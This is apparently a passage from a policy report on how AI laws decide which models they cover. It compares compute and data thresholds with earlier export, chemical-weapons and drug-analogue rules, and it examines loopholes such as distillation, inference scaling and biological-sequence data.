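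Chief Judge Hug withdrew that opinion within five months so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place because the government issued its new rules first. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of those rules. A judge then dismissed the suit because Bernstein no longer faced a real threat.

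A different appeals court set a precedent that still stands. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the Constitution protects source code, but that a court weighing a restriction should consider what the code can do. The government has to show that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce it. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed this test.

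A company that wanted to publish model weights could cite both judges, but their reasoning doesn't fit weights well. Fletcher protected source code because people read it, and she stressed that not all software is expressive. Nobody learns what a developer thinks by reading billions of weights. A court might therefore protect a paper and the training code but still let the government require a license to publish the weights. Either way, her objections to the procedure suggest that a licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a court would be easier to defend than one that leaves everything to an official's discretion.

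### AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips used to train AI models. A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips together. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

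Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of its next chip and called it the H800. These chips were worse for training, but not by enough to achieve the rule's purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

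The department rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange threshold, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing a chip's connections. It also limited performance per square millimetre of chip, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. For chips of moderate density, a lower band of controls began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 had only about 15 per cent of the calculating speed of Nvidia's H100, so this time the rule did make the product worse for training. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can answer users.

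Later changes to the limit were political. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world and to some model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May. In April 2025 the new administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and by August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 for a 25 per cent share. The following month the department began considering case by case applications for chips scoring below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. These changes came about because the government had changed its mind about what the limit was for, whereas the MTOPS limits had been raised because ordinary products were catching up with them.

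### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, combines a rule about purpose with lists of chemicals. Under the rule, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The three lists, called schedules, name chemicals and chemical families, and determine what members must declare and what inspectors may routinely check. Sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, is on the strictest list. Phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics, is on the loosest, and a plant has to declare it only above 30 tonnes a year.

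The ban does not depend on the lists, so a gap in them does not make a weapon legal. Chlorine is on none of the lists, since cities use it to clean drinking water. The treaty's investigators still concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had broken the ban by dropping chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Also in 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the lists did not name. In November 2019 the member states added four entries covering Novichoks and related agents, their first change to the lists. Nine months later somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The treaty's laboratories found that it resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed; the ban still covered it.

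This arrangement has lasted partly because errors in the lists do little harm. Inspectors lose some information if a chemical is left out, and manufacturers have some extra paperwork if one is listed unnecessarily. The lists also have no technical threshold that industrial progress would make outdated, since the toxicity of a chemical such as sarin does not change.

The purpose rule has been harder to keep in place, because members can stretch the permitted purposes, which include law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol related to the painkiller fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. The member states did not decide until 2021 that law enforcement excludes spraying people with chemicals of this kind. Even a well-drafted definition cannot stop a government that is willing to violate it, as Douma shows.

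### Drug analogues

In the early 1980s, underground chemists in the United States slightly altered fentanyl so that the product was not on the list of illegal drugs. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The Act lets prosecutors treat an unlisted substance as illegal if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, it has (or the seller claims it has) a similar effect, and the seller intends people to consume it.

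The Federal Analogue Act stopped chemists from evading drug controls by changing a single atom, but chemists have no agreed measure of how similar two molecules are. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado threw out charges over a drug called AET after experts disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough to a controlled drug's. He held that the law was too vague for the defendants to know that they were committing a crime. Regulators added AET to the list of controlled drugs by name the following year.

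Most courts have upheld the act, largely by requiring proof of what the defendant knew. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must show that the seller knew either that the law controlled the substance or what features made it an analogue. McFadden had sold stimulants as "bath salts", in packets labelled "not for human consumption". A requirement of intent encourages false labels like this one because they are easy to add, though juries need not believe them. In another case that year, *United States v. Makkar*, two Oklahoma shopkeepers had asked the police to test the incense they sold and had offered to stop selling it in the meantime. The appeals court overturned their convictions because the trial judge had let jurors infer from the men's knowledge of the incense's effects that they also knew its chemical structure.

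Congress has since relied more on detailed definitions. A 2012 law banned synthetic cannabinoids by chemical class, and a 2025 law made permanent a ban on fentanyl variants, defined by which parts of the molecule have been changed. These definitions resemble Kaplow's third option, a detailed rule written in advance.

A law that covered any AI model "substantially similar" to a known dangerous one would have the same problems. Experts would disagree about which models were similar enough, and if the law punished only developers who knew what their models could do, developers would have a reason not to test their models.

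### What aged and what lasted

All three numerical limits were easy to apply when they took effect, but none measured the hazard directly, and all three moved within a few years. Officials raised the MTOPS limit as better computers went on sale, and dropped the key-length limit because legitimate users needed strong encryption as much as spies did. Nvidia could also see from the chip limits exactly how much performance to remove. These cases don't prove that a numerical limit must fail, and the encryption controls held for decades while few civilians wanted the product. But the government moved each limit once a large legitimate market had grown up around it.

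The 1998 statute on computer exports shows how hard it is to keep a threshold tied to its purpose through procedure alone. It required the President to assess the military consequences of each increase in the threshold. GAO repeatedly found the assessments inadequate, but the increases took effect anyway.

Lists give clear notice but cover only what their drafters thought of. Purpose tests also cover new inventions, but they require proof of intent. The chemical treaty uses lists to direct inspections and a purpose test to define the offence. The drug laws are harsher, because a person can go to prison if a jury finds two molecules similar. That is why vagueness has troubled American courts more than it has troubled the treaty's members.

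### Where AI models differ

Computers, chips and nerve agents are physical. A smuggler has to move each one across a border, and a poisoner who has used up a batch has to make another, which gives the police a second chance to catch them. A copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing, and using it doesn't use it up. This weakens a purpose test in particular. A hospital may have an excellent reason to hold the weights, but a terrorist would want the same weights, and one leak could supply everybody.

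Encryption software is a closer comparison, because nobody could recall Pretty Good Privacy once it was on the internet. But Zimmermann wrote it with no previous experience in cryptography, whereas training a frontier model takes a lot of money and hardware. A government therefore has a chance to act before anyone releases a dangerous model, and it never had that chance with encryption.

That chance shrinks as the resources needed for a fixed capability fall. A given weapons calculation always needed roughly the same computer, so officials could have kept the MTOPS threshold at the level of the hazard if they had been willing to burden more and more ordinary buyers. A fixed AI threshold, by contrast, would eventually miss the hazard. Suppose an ability first appears in models that use ten times the threshold level of resources, and the resources it needs halve every year. After a little more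 than three years, someone could build a model with that ability below the threshold.

A list of dangerous models would go out of date quickly for the same reason: a cheaper model with the same ability would soon appear under another name. A list of dangerous abilities should last longer, since helping a novice grow smallpox will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now unless defences improve. But it would be harder to apply than a list of chemicals, because a chemist can identify sarin from a sample, whereas someone would have to find out what a model can do before deciding whether the list covers it.

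## Training compute

Legislators in Europe and the United States usually use training compute to decide which models their AI laws cover, because developers can estimate it before a model exists. The calculation takes minutes. But compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it.

### Counting operations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training it predicts each next token, and the computer then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change to improve the prediction. The forward step takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward step about four. For a model with $P$ weights, also called parameters, and $D$ training tokens, the total is therefore about

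$$C \approx 6PD$$

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The result depends on choosing the right $P$. If $P$ includes all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, the formula gives about $6 \times 10^{25}$, eighteen times the correct figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define $P$ as the total number of parameters, but offer the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A regulator who overlooked that condition would put DeepSeek-V3 far above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$, although training the model took only a third of that amount.

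Developers may also start from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips $N$, the time in seconds $L$, each chip's top speed $H$ and the average share of that speed they achieve, $U$:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

The Commission gives the example of an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At half of a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second, that comes to about $10^{23}$ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Reaching $10^{26}$ would take about ten thousand A100s running at that speed for a year, so no developer would do it by accident.

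The Commission accepts any estimate of training compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a 30 per cent error equals little more than two months of growth and matters only for a model already close to the threshold.

### What counts as training

The formula describes pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, carefully chosen datasets. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Some of the data is synthetic, generated by another model.

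The Commission's general rule is to count all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities. If a developer privately generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, synthetic data that anyone can download, and the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out the training of any larger model it distilled into the new one. New York's statute likewise counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model.

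Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the evidence linking compute to performance comes from pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total. Counting fine-tuning would also require a regulator to measure the same model again each time somebody fine-tuned it. This advice was reasonable in 2024, although they acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. It is much weaker now. In July 2025 xAI announced that its reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had reached the scale of pre-training, so counting only pre-training could miss half of a model's training compute.

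The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, the modification would have to use more than $10^{25}$. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The test is relative because training a larger model on the same new data takes more computation.

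The Commission admits that few modifications are currently this large, so the one-third rule spares most firms that adapt existing models. But the rule doesn't track hazard closely. Somebody could use a tiny fraction of a model's original training compute to fine-tune it on virology papers, and the rule would not normally make them responsible for the result.

### The lines in law

American legislators have settled on a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. At fourfold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs increases tenfold in about twenty months.

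| Law or bill | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| President Biden's order of 2023 | $10^{26}$ | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
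| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Much the same as California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $10^{26}$ | The same, plus independent audits | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | $10^{26}$ | Publish a safety framework, undergo yearly independent audits | Bill, introduced July 2026 |

Biden's order set a lower threshold, $10^{23}$ operations, for biological models. Like California, the other two states reserve the heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

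The bill tracker PolicyRisk summarises the compute threshold in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, as more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the original training and major updates. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. The draft Great American AI Act, another federal proposal, uses the same figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

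The number seems to have become a focal point in Schelling's sense. Each legislature could have picked its own, but a figure that others already use is easier to defend and to comply with. The duties have been less stable, and Illinois added to them without changing the criterion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as built on the California and New York template, with a mandatory outside audit added. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that no other state had required one.

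### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as the criterion. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as its developer uses more compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. Models with lower error usually have broader abilities, and so more ways to cause harm. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small firms. Cloud companies could check how much compute was used without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will normally get a weaker, less dangerous model.

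Under one proposal, a training-compute threshold would act only as a trigger. A developer whose model crosses it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs.

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that the link between compute and risk is too weak even for this. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case. Cleaner data, better fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without a matching increase in compute. Risk also depends on things compute doesn't measure, such as what the training data contained and how people use the model. Thresholds set above every existing model would do nothing about present harms, and developers would have a reason to optimise for the number. Cohere sells AI models and would have to comply with such rules, but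 its motives don't affect the technical points.

Cohere points out that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon 180B, a model more than twenty times larger. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares the models' sizes rather than their training compute. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so by the $6PD$ formula, training it took about a fifth as much compute. That fivefold saving still supports Hooker's argument, but much less strongly than the difference in size suggests.

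Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they give thresholds, which is to filter models for later tests. They argue that efficiency improves gradually, which leaves regulators time to adjust the threshold, and that other laws can deal with some of the dangerous small models. This answers the complaint about harmless models above the threshold better than the complaint about dangerous ones below it, because later tests can clear the harmless models, but nobody is obliged to test a model below the threshold.

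Hooker's proposals also leave more room for thresholds than her criticisms might suggest. Cohere recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting compute and additional measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also favour updating and supplementing thresholds. Their main disagreement with Hooker is about how useful compute is until there is a better measure that can be used as early.

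### Getting more from less compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to improve a model while keeping its official training compute low. The simplest is to build a model just under the threshold and then fine-tune it heavily. Biden's order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Counting all of it would be impractical, because people have published tens of thousands of modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute.

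They derive that figure from a scaling law. Random variation between training runs changes a model's prediction error by about 1 per cent, so an improvement of 2 per cent is the smallest that researchers can confidently detect. If error falls with the 0.15 power of compute, that improvement requires multiplying compute by

$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

This is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up. But the calculation is about average error over all kinds of text, and a model could learn one hazardous skill without changing that average much. The EU and New York now count fine-tuning by the same developer anyway, which closes most of this loophole.

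Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training those. The enlarged model learns faster than one trained from scratch, with savings of 20 to 76 per cent in experiments. A cumulative count would include the compute from both stages, but the total would still be lower than the same ability used to require.

Distillation can save more. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about tenfold, so a developer might match the ability of a $10^{26}$ model with $10^{25}$. That is close to a best case. In one experiment they cite, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In another, a small model took fifty times less compute than its teacher, but that alone doesn't show that it was equally able. A company could also train a large teacher, keep it in-house, and sell only a distilled student that falls below the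 threshold. Whether that worked would depend on whether the law covers unreleased models.

The remaining route is to use less compute in training and more in inference, which means running the trained model. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it generate many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can substitute for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

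These ratios suggest the loophole is wider for some hazards than others. Generating a thousand answers helps most when a computer can pick out the good one. A hacker can run a thousand candidate attacks on a copy of the target software to see which succeed. A novice with a thousand protocols for growing a virus has no such test, although longer reasoning might still improve each protocol.

The extra cost also deters large companies more than attackers. A company with millions of customers can't afford to spend a thousand times more on every request, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge. An attacker who needs only one good answer might be willing to pay that much.

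In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary scheme attach no duties to inference. He adds that developers can also make a model more capable without training by connecting it to software tools and a lasting memory. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. But the developer calculates that total before release, and users decide later how much inference to run. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn how much they ran.

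### New York's distillation clause

New York tried to close one of these routes, distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that $10^{26}$ operations cost around $100 million at the time, so $5 million would have bought about $5 \times 10^{24}$. The clause therefore reached models trained with about one-twentieth of the operations in the main threshold.

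The clause defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This wording would have raised the same difficulty as the drug-analogue law. The definition also would not have covered training a model as large as the original.

The clause reached fewer developers than it first seems to, because the act's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training covered models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have produced a covered model without owing any duties for it. The clause mainly stopped the largest developers from avoiding the act's duties when they sold distilled versions of their own models.

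Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which lawmakers introduced as an amendment in January. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million condition but kept the compute threshold of $10^{26}$. The amendment also weakened the duty on large developers. The original act forbade them to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, whereas the new text from the New York State Senate relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports.

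Dropping the clause made the law easier to administer, since a developer no longer has to trace a model's ancestry or compare its abilities with its teacher's. But it also reopened the loophole the clause addressed, which will matter more as distillation improves.

### A fixed line errs both ways

About twenty known models had crossed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2024, and none had crossed $10^{26}$, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch projects about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a model that barely crosses $10^{26}$ in 2030 will have used hundreds of times less compute than that year's leaders. A threshold meant to cover a handful of frontier models would by then cover a large part of the industry.

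Meanwhile, better training methods carry any fixed ability downwards. With a threefold yearly gain, what needed $10^{26}$ operations needs only $10^{25}$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

Threefold a year is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch's researchers that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the ends of that range, a tenfold reduction takes about seventeen months or nearly four years. One rate may not fit every model, however. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past gain came from methods that save more compute in larger training runs, and that progress for small models had been far slower. The compute needed for a hazardous ability might therefore fall quickly from $10^{26}$ to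 $10^{25}$ and then more slowly towards what a hobbyist can afford.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running an already trained model, and its fall also reflects cheaper chips and smaller models. It matters to an attacker who wants to run a model heavily, but it doesn't show how quickly training needs are falling. Putting 13 into the formula above would misleadingly suggest that a compute line loses a factor of ten in under eleven months.

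A threshold based only on compute can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, well above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, took less than a tenth as much, which put it below the threshold, but it beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

Training compute also doesn't indicate what a model is for. The European Commission treats a lower threshold, $10^{23}$, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but has to add exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather doesn't count as general-purpose, even if its training took ten times that amount.

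### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

How well a compute threshold works depends on which of Toner's two kinds of target a law has. The EU's AI Act openly targets the frontier. It concerns abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. The American state laws are less consistent. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, a fixed capability, but the law covers that risk only in models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

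For either target, compute is easy for the developer to administer, but the developer's figure is harder to check. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of verifying it. Cloud companies' billing records would help, but they don't cover a developer's own data centre. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's activity with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take up to four years to develop and about four more to spread widely. Until then, regulators depend largely on developers' honesty and on the penalties for lying.

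A compute threshold is much easier to set when the target is frontier models than when it is a specific dangerous capability. For frontier models, a regulator can look at the largest recent training runs and set the threshold just below them. But nobody knows in advance how much compute will produce a model that can guide a novice through making smallpox, and testing can only show that a model has this ability after it has been trained.

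Competition gives a training compute threshold some protection against gaming at the frontier. A company that wants the best model in the world will usually use every efficient method available and a huge amount of compute, so it has little to gain from staying under the threshold. A developer aiming for a fixed capability level can stop once it gets there, and distillation or heavier inference may let it do so while keeping its counted training compute low. Circumvention is also harder at the frontier. Someone who wants the newest abilities has to build or obtain one of a few very expensive models, whereas a terrorist who needs only a particular ability can wait until a model below the threshold has it.

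Regulators could adjust the threshold, but the direction depends on what it is meant to capture. At the rates above, a threshold for frontier models should rise fourfold each year to keep up with the largest training runs, while a threshold for a fixed level of capability should fall by two-thirds each year to keep up with efficiency gains. The ratio between the two therefore grows twelvefold every year. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the right direction isn't obvious. They list better efficiency as a reason to lower the threshold and the growing burden on small developers as a reason to raise it.

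An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations in 2024. This would have tied the law to one level of ability as methods improved. It would also have lost most of the simplicity of counting operations, since a developer would have had to predict its model's performance and compare it with an older standard. Legislators removed the wording before the final vote.

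Lowering a plain numerical threshold leads to Toner's shrinking-uranium problem. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models trained on more than $10^{25}$ operations at the end of 2024, fewer than 40 with models above $10^{24}$, and hundreds of models above $10^{23}$. A threshold that started at $10^{26}$ and fell to match a threefold yearly gain would reach $10^{23}$ in a little over six years. Ten A100s could perform that many operations in a year, so the regulator would be trying to supervise equipment small enough to fit in a cupboard.

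A compute line can therefore help against a fixed hazard for a limited time. The earliest models with a new ability will probably be among the largest, so the line is likely to cover them. If the ability first appears at $10^{27}$ operations and the compute needed for it falls threefold each year, a line at $10^{26}$ keeps covering new models that have it for about two years. Distillation could shorten that period sharply, because a tenfold reduction in compute equals about two years of ordinary progress and is available as soon as somebody can query the larger model.

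## Type of training data

A rule based on type of training data covers a model because of the data it was trained on, regardless of the model's size or its developer's plans for it. The main proposals concern biological data, especially sequences, which are strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A genome model learns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text.

European law instead considers the kind of content a model produces. Under the EU guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it exceeds the threshold of $10^{23}$ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The European Commission chose these outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Output is a reasonable sign of versatility, but a narrow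 model can still be dangerous. A model that generates only DNA would probably fall outside the definition, as a weather model does. It would then be exempt from the AI Act's strictest duties however dangerous it was, because those duties apply only to a subset of general-purpose models.

### Why biology invites a data line

Biological design tools are models trained on biological data to help scientists design proteins or other biological agents. Some predict the shape a protein will fold into, and others propose proteins that don't exist in nature. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) explain that accurate predictions reduce the laboratory work needed to develop a vaccine or a pathogen. They worry mainly that a design tool could help an expert make something more transmissible or lethal than any known pathogen, whereas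 the usual worry about chatbots is that a novice might manage to make a known one. They expected the danger to come first from well-resourced and competent groups, such as state weapons programmes.

General compute thresholds miss most of these tools. RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, has 130 million parameters and took four weeks to train on eight graphics processors. Moulange and colleagues estimate that the training used no more than $3.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations and cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. A threshold of $10^{26}$ operations is about 270,000 times higher. A threshold low enough to include RoseTTAFold would also cover an enormous number of harmless models, so a regulator who wants to cover design tools needs another way to identify them.

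Unlike the companies that build frontier models, many developers of design tools work in university laboratories or start-ups in different countries, and they usually publish their weights so that other scientists can check and extend the work. A regulator would have to find them all and explain the rules to them, and few have compliance staff. Moulange and colleagues add that nobody had yet worked out which properties of a design tool are associated with danger. The type of data used to train the tool is one candidate.

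### The biological-sequence line of 2023

President Biden's 2023 executive order combined a data type with a compute threshold. Developers had to report any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ if they had used "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). The order didn't require them to get permission to train or release a model.

The biological threshold was a stopgap until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. Mondaq's *Commerce BIS Proposes Rule to Require Reporting from Companies* summarises the rule the department proposed in 2024. It lists two triggers for reporting, training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and large computing clusters, and no separate threshold for biology. President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished the rule.

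The line would have caught large genome models. Evo 2, an open-weight model from 2025 that predicts the effects of mutations and designs new genomes, learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA. It reads one letter at a time, so each counts as a token. By the $6PD$ formula, a model that reads that much DNA once crosses $10^{23}$ operations if it has more than about 1.9 billion parameters:

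$$P = \frac{10^{23}}{6 \times (9 \times 10^{12})} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{9}$$

That is small for a language model, so developers would have had to report any serious attempt to model genomes on this scale. But RoseTTAFold used about 270 times less computation than even this lower threshold, so the order would not have covered it or any tool like it.

The word "primarily" causes a bigger problem. Suppose a company trains a general model with just under $10^{26}$ operations, and 5 per cent of its data consists of biological sequences. The company uses almost $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations on sequences, nearly fifty times the biological threshold. It still doesn't have to report the model, because most of the data is not biological and the total is below the general threshold. A university that trained a model only on sequences, with a fortieth of the operations the company used on them, would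 have to report it.

The order didn't define "primarily". If it meant more than half, a developer could use up to $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations on sequences without having to report, five hundred times the biological threshold, as long as it used slightly more on other material. This also makes the rule easy to evade. A developer that planned to use $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations on viral genomes could avoid reporting by using slightly more than that on ordinary text as well. That would roughly double its computing bill, but the model might know just as much about viruses.

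Counting only the operations spent on sequences would close this gap. A developer that knows what share of its tokens are sequences can easily calculate this number. But a general model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would then cross the biological threshold if sequences made up 0.1 per cent of its data. As training runs grew, the threshold would cover more general models, including some whose training data contained sequences only because it included scientific websites. This might be acceptable if the developer only has to file a report, but not if it needs a licence.

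The order also treated all sequences alike, so a model trained on wheat genomes was treated the same as one trained on influenza viruses. It covered only sequences, not measurements of what they do, such as how tightly a viral protein binds to a human cell. Some biosecurity researchers think those measurements are more dangerous than the sequences.

### Grading the data

In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments control access to the most hazardous biological data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed version in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which would apply mainly to the laboratories and databases that hold the data, before any developer trains a model. They argue that computing power and code are now easy to get, while good biological data still take money and expertise to produce. They sort the data into five biosecurity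 data levels by what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
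| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Users with approval for a particular use, working in a secure facility |
| 4 | What makes altered viruses with pandemic potential worse than their natural relatives | Users who pass screening in advance, under the closest monitoring |

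At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they run their programs on the data and take out only results that someone has checked. If they trained a model on very hazardous data there, they couldn't take the weights out. Health researchers in Britain and the United States already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

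Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that specify families of viruses, types of experiment and quantities of data. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying projects itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The board would be restricting what scientists may publish, so it matters that clear rules, a deadline and an appeal would also meet the objections Judge Fletcher raised to licensing encryption code.

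The board would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants, unlike many earlier American rules on risky research. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of basic research, to run the system permanently, because a funder may be too lenient towards research it pays for. They would accept NIH rules temporarily if Congress were slow to act.

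The levels are not yet precise enough to apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing federal policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because non-experts have to interpret a vague phrase. But their own definitions use the same phrase to describe what data would enable a model to learn. They acknowledge that the board would still have to turn these definitions into objective classifications.

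They also warn that they may have misjudged which data are hazardous. They based the higher levels on the assumption that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a body. Yet several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If larger models generalise well from sequences, level 1 data might be much more dangerous than they assumed.

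### Researchers' objections

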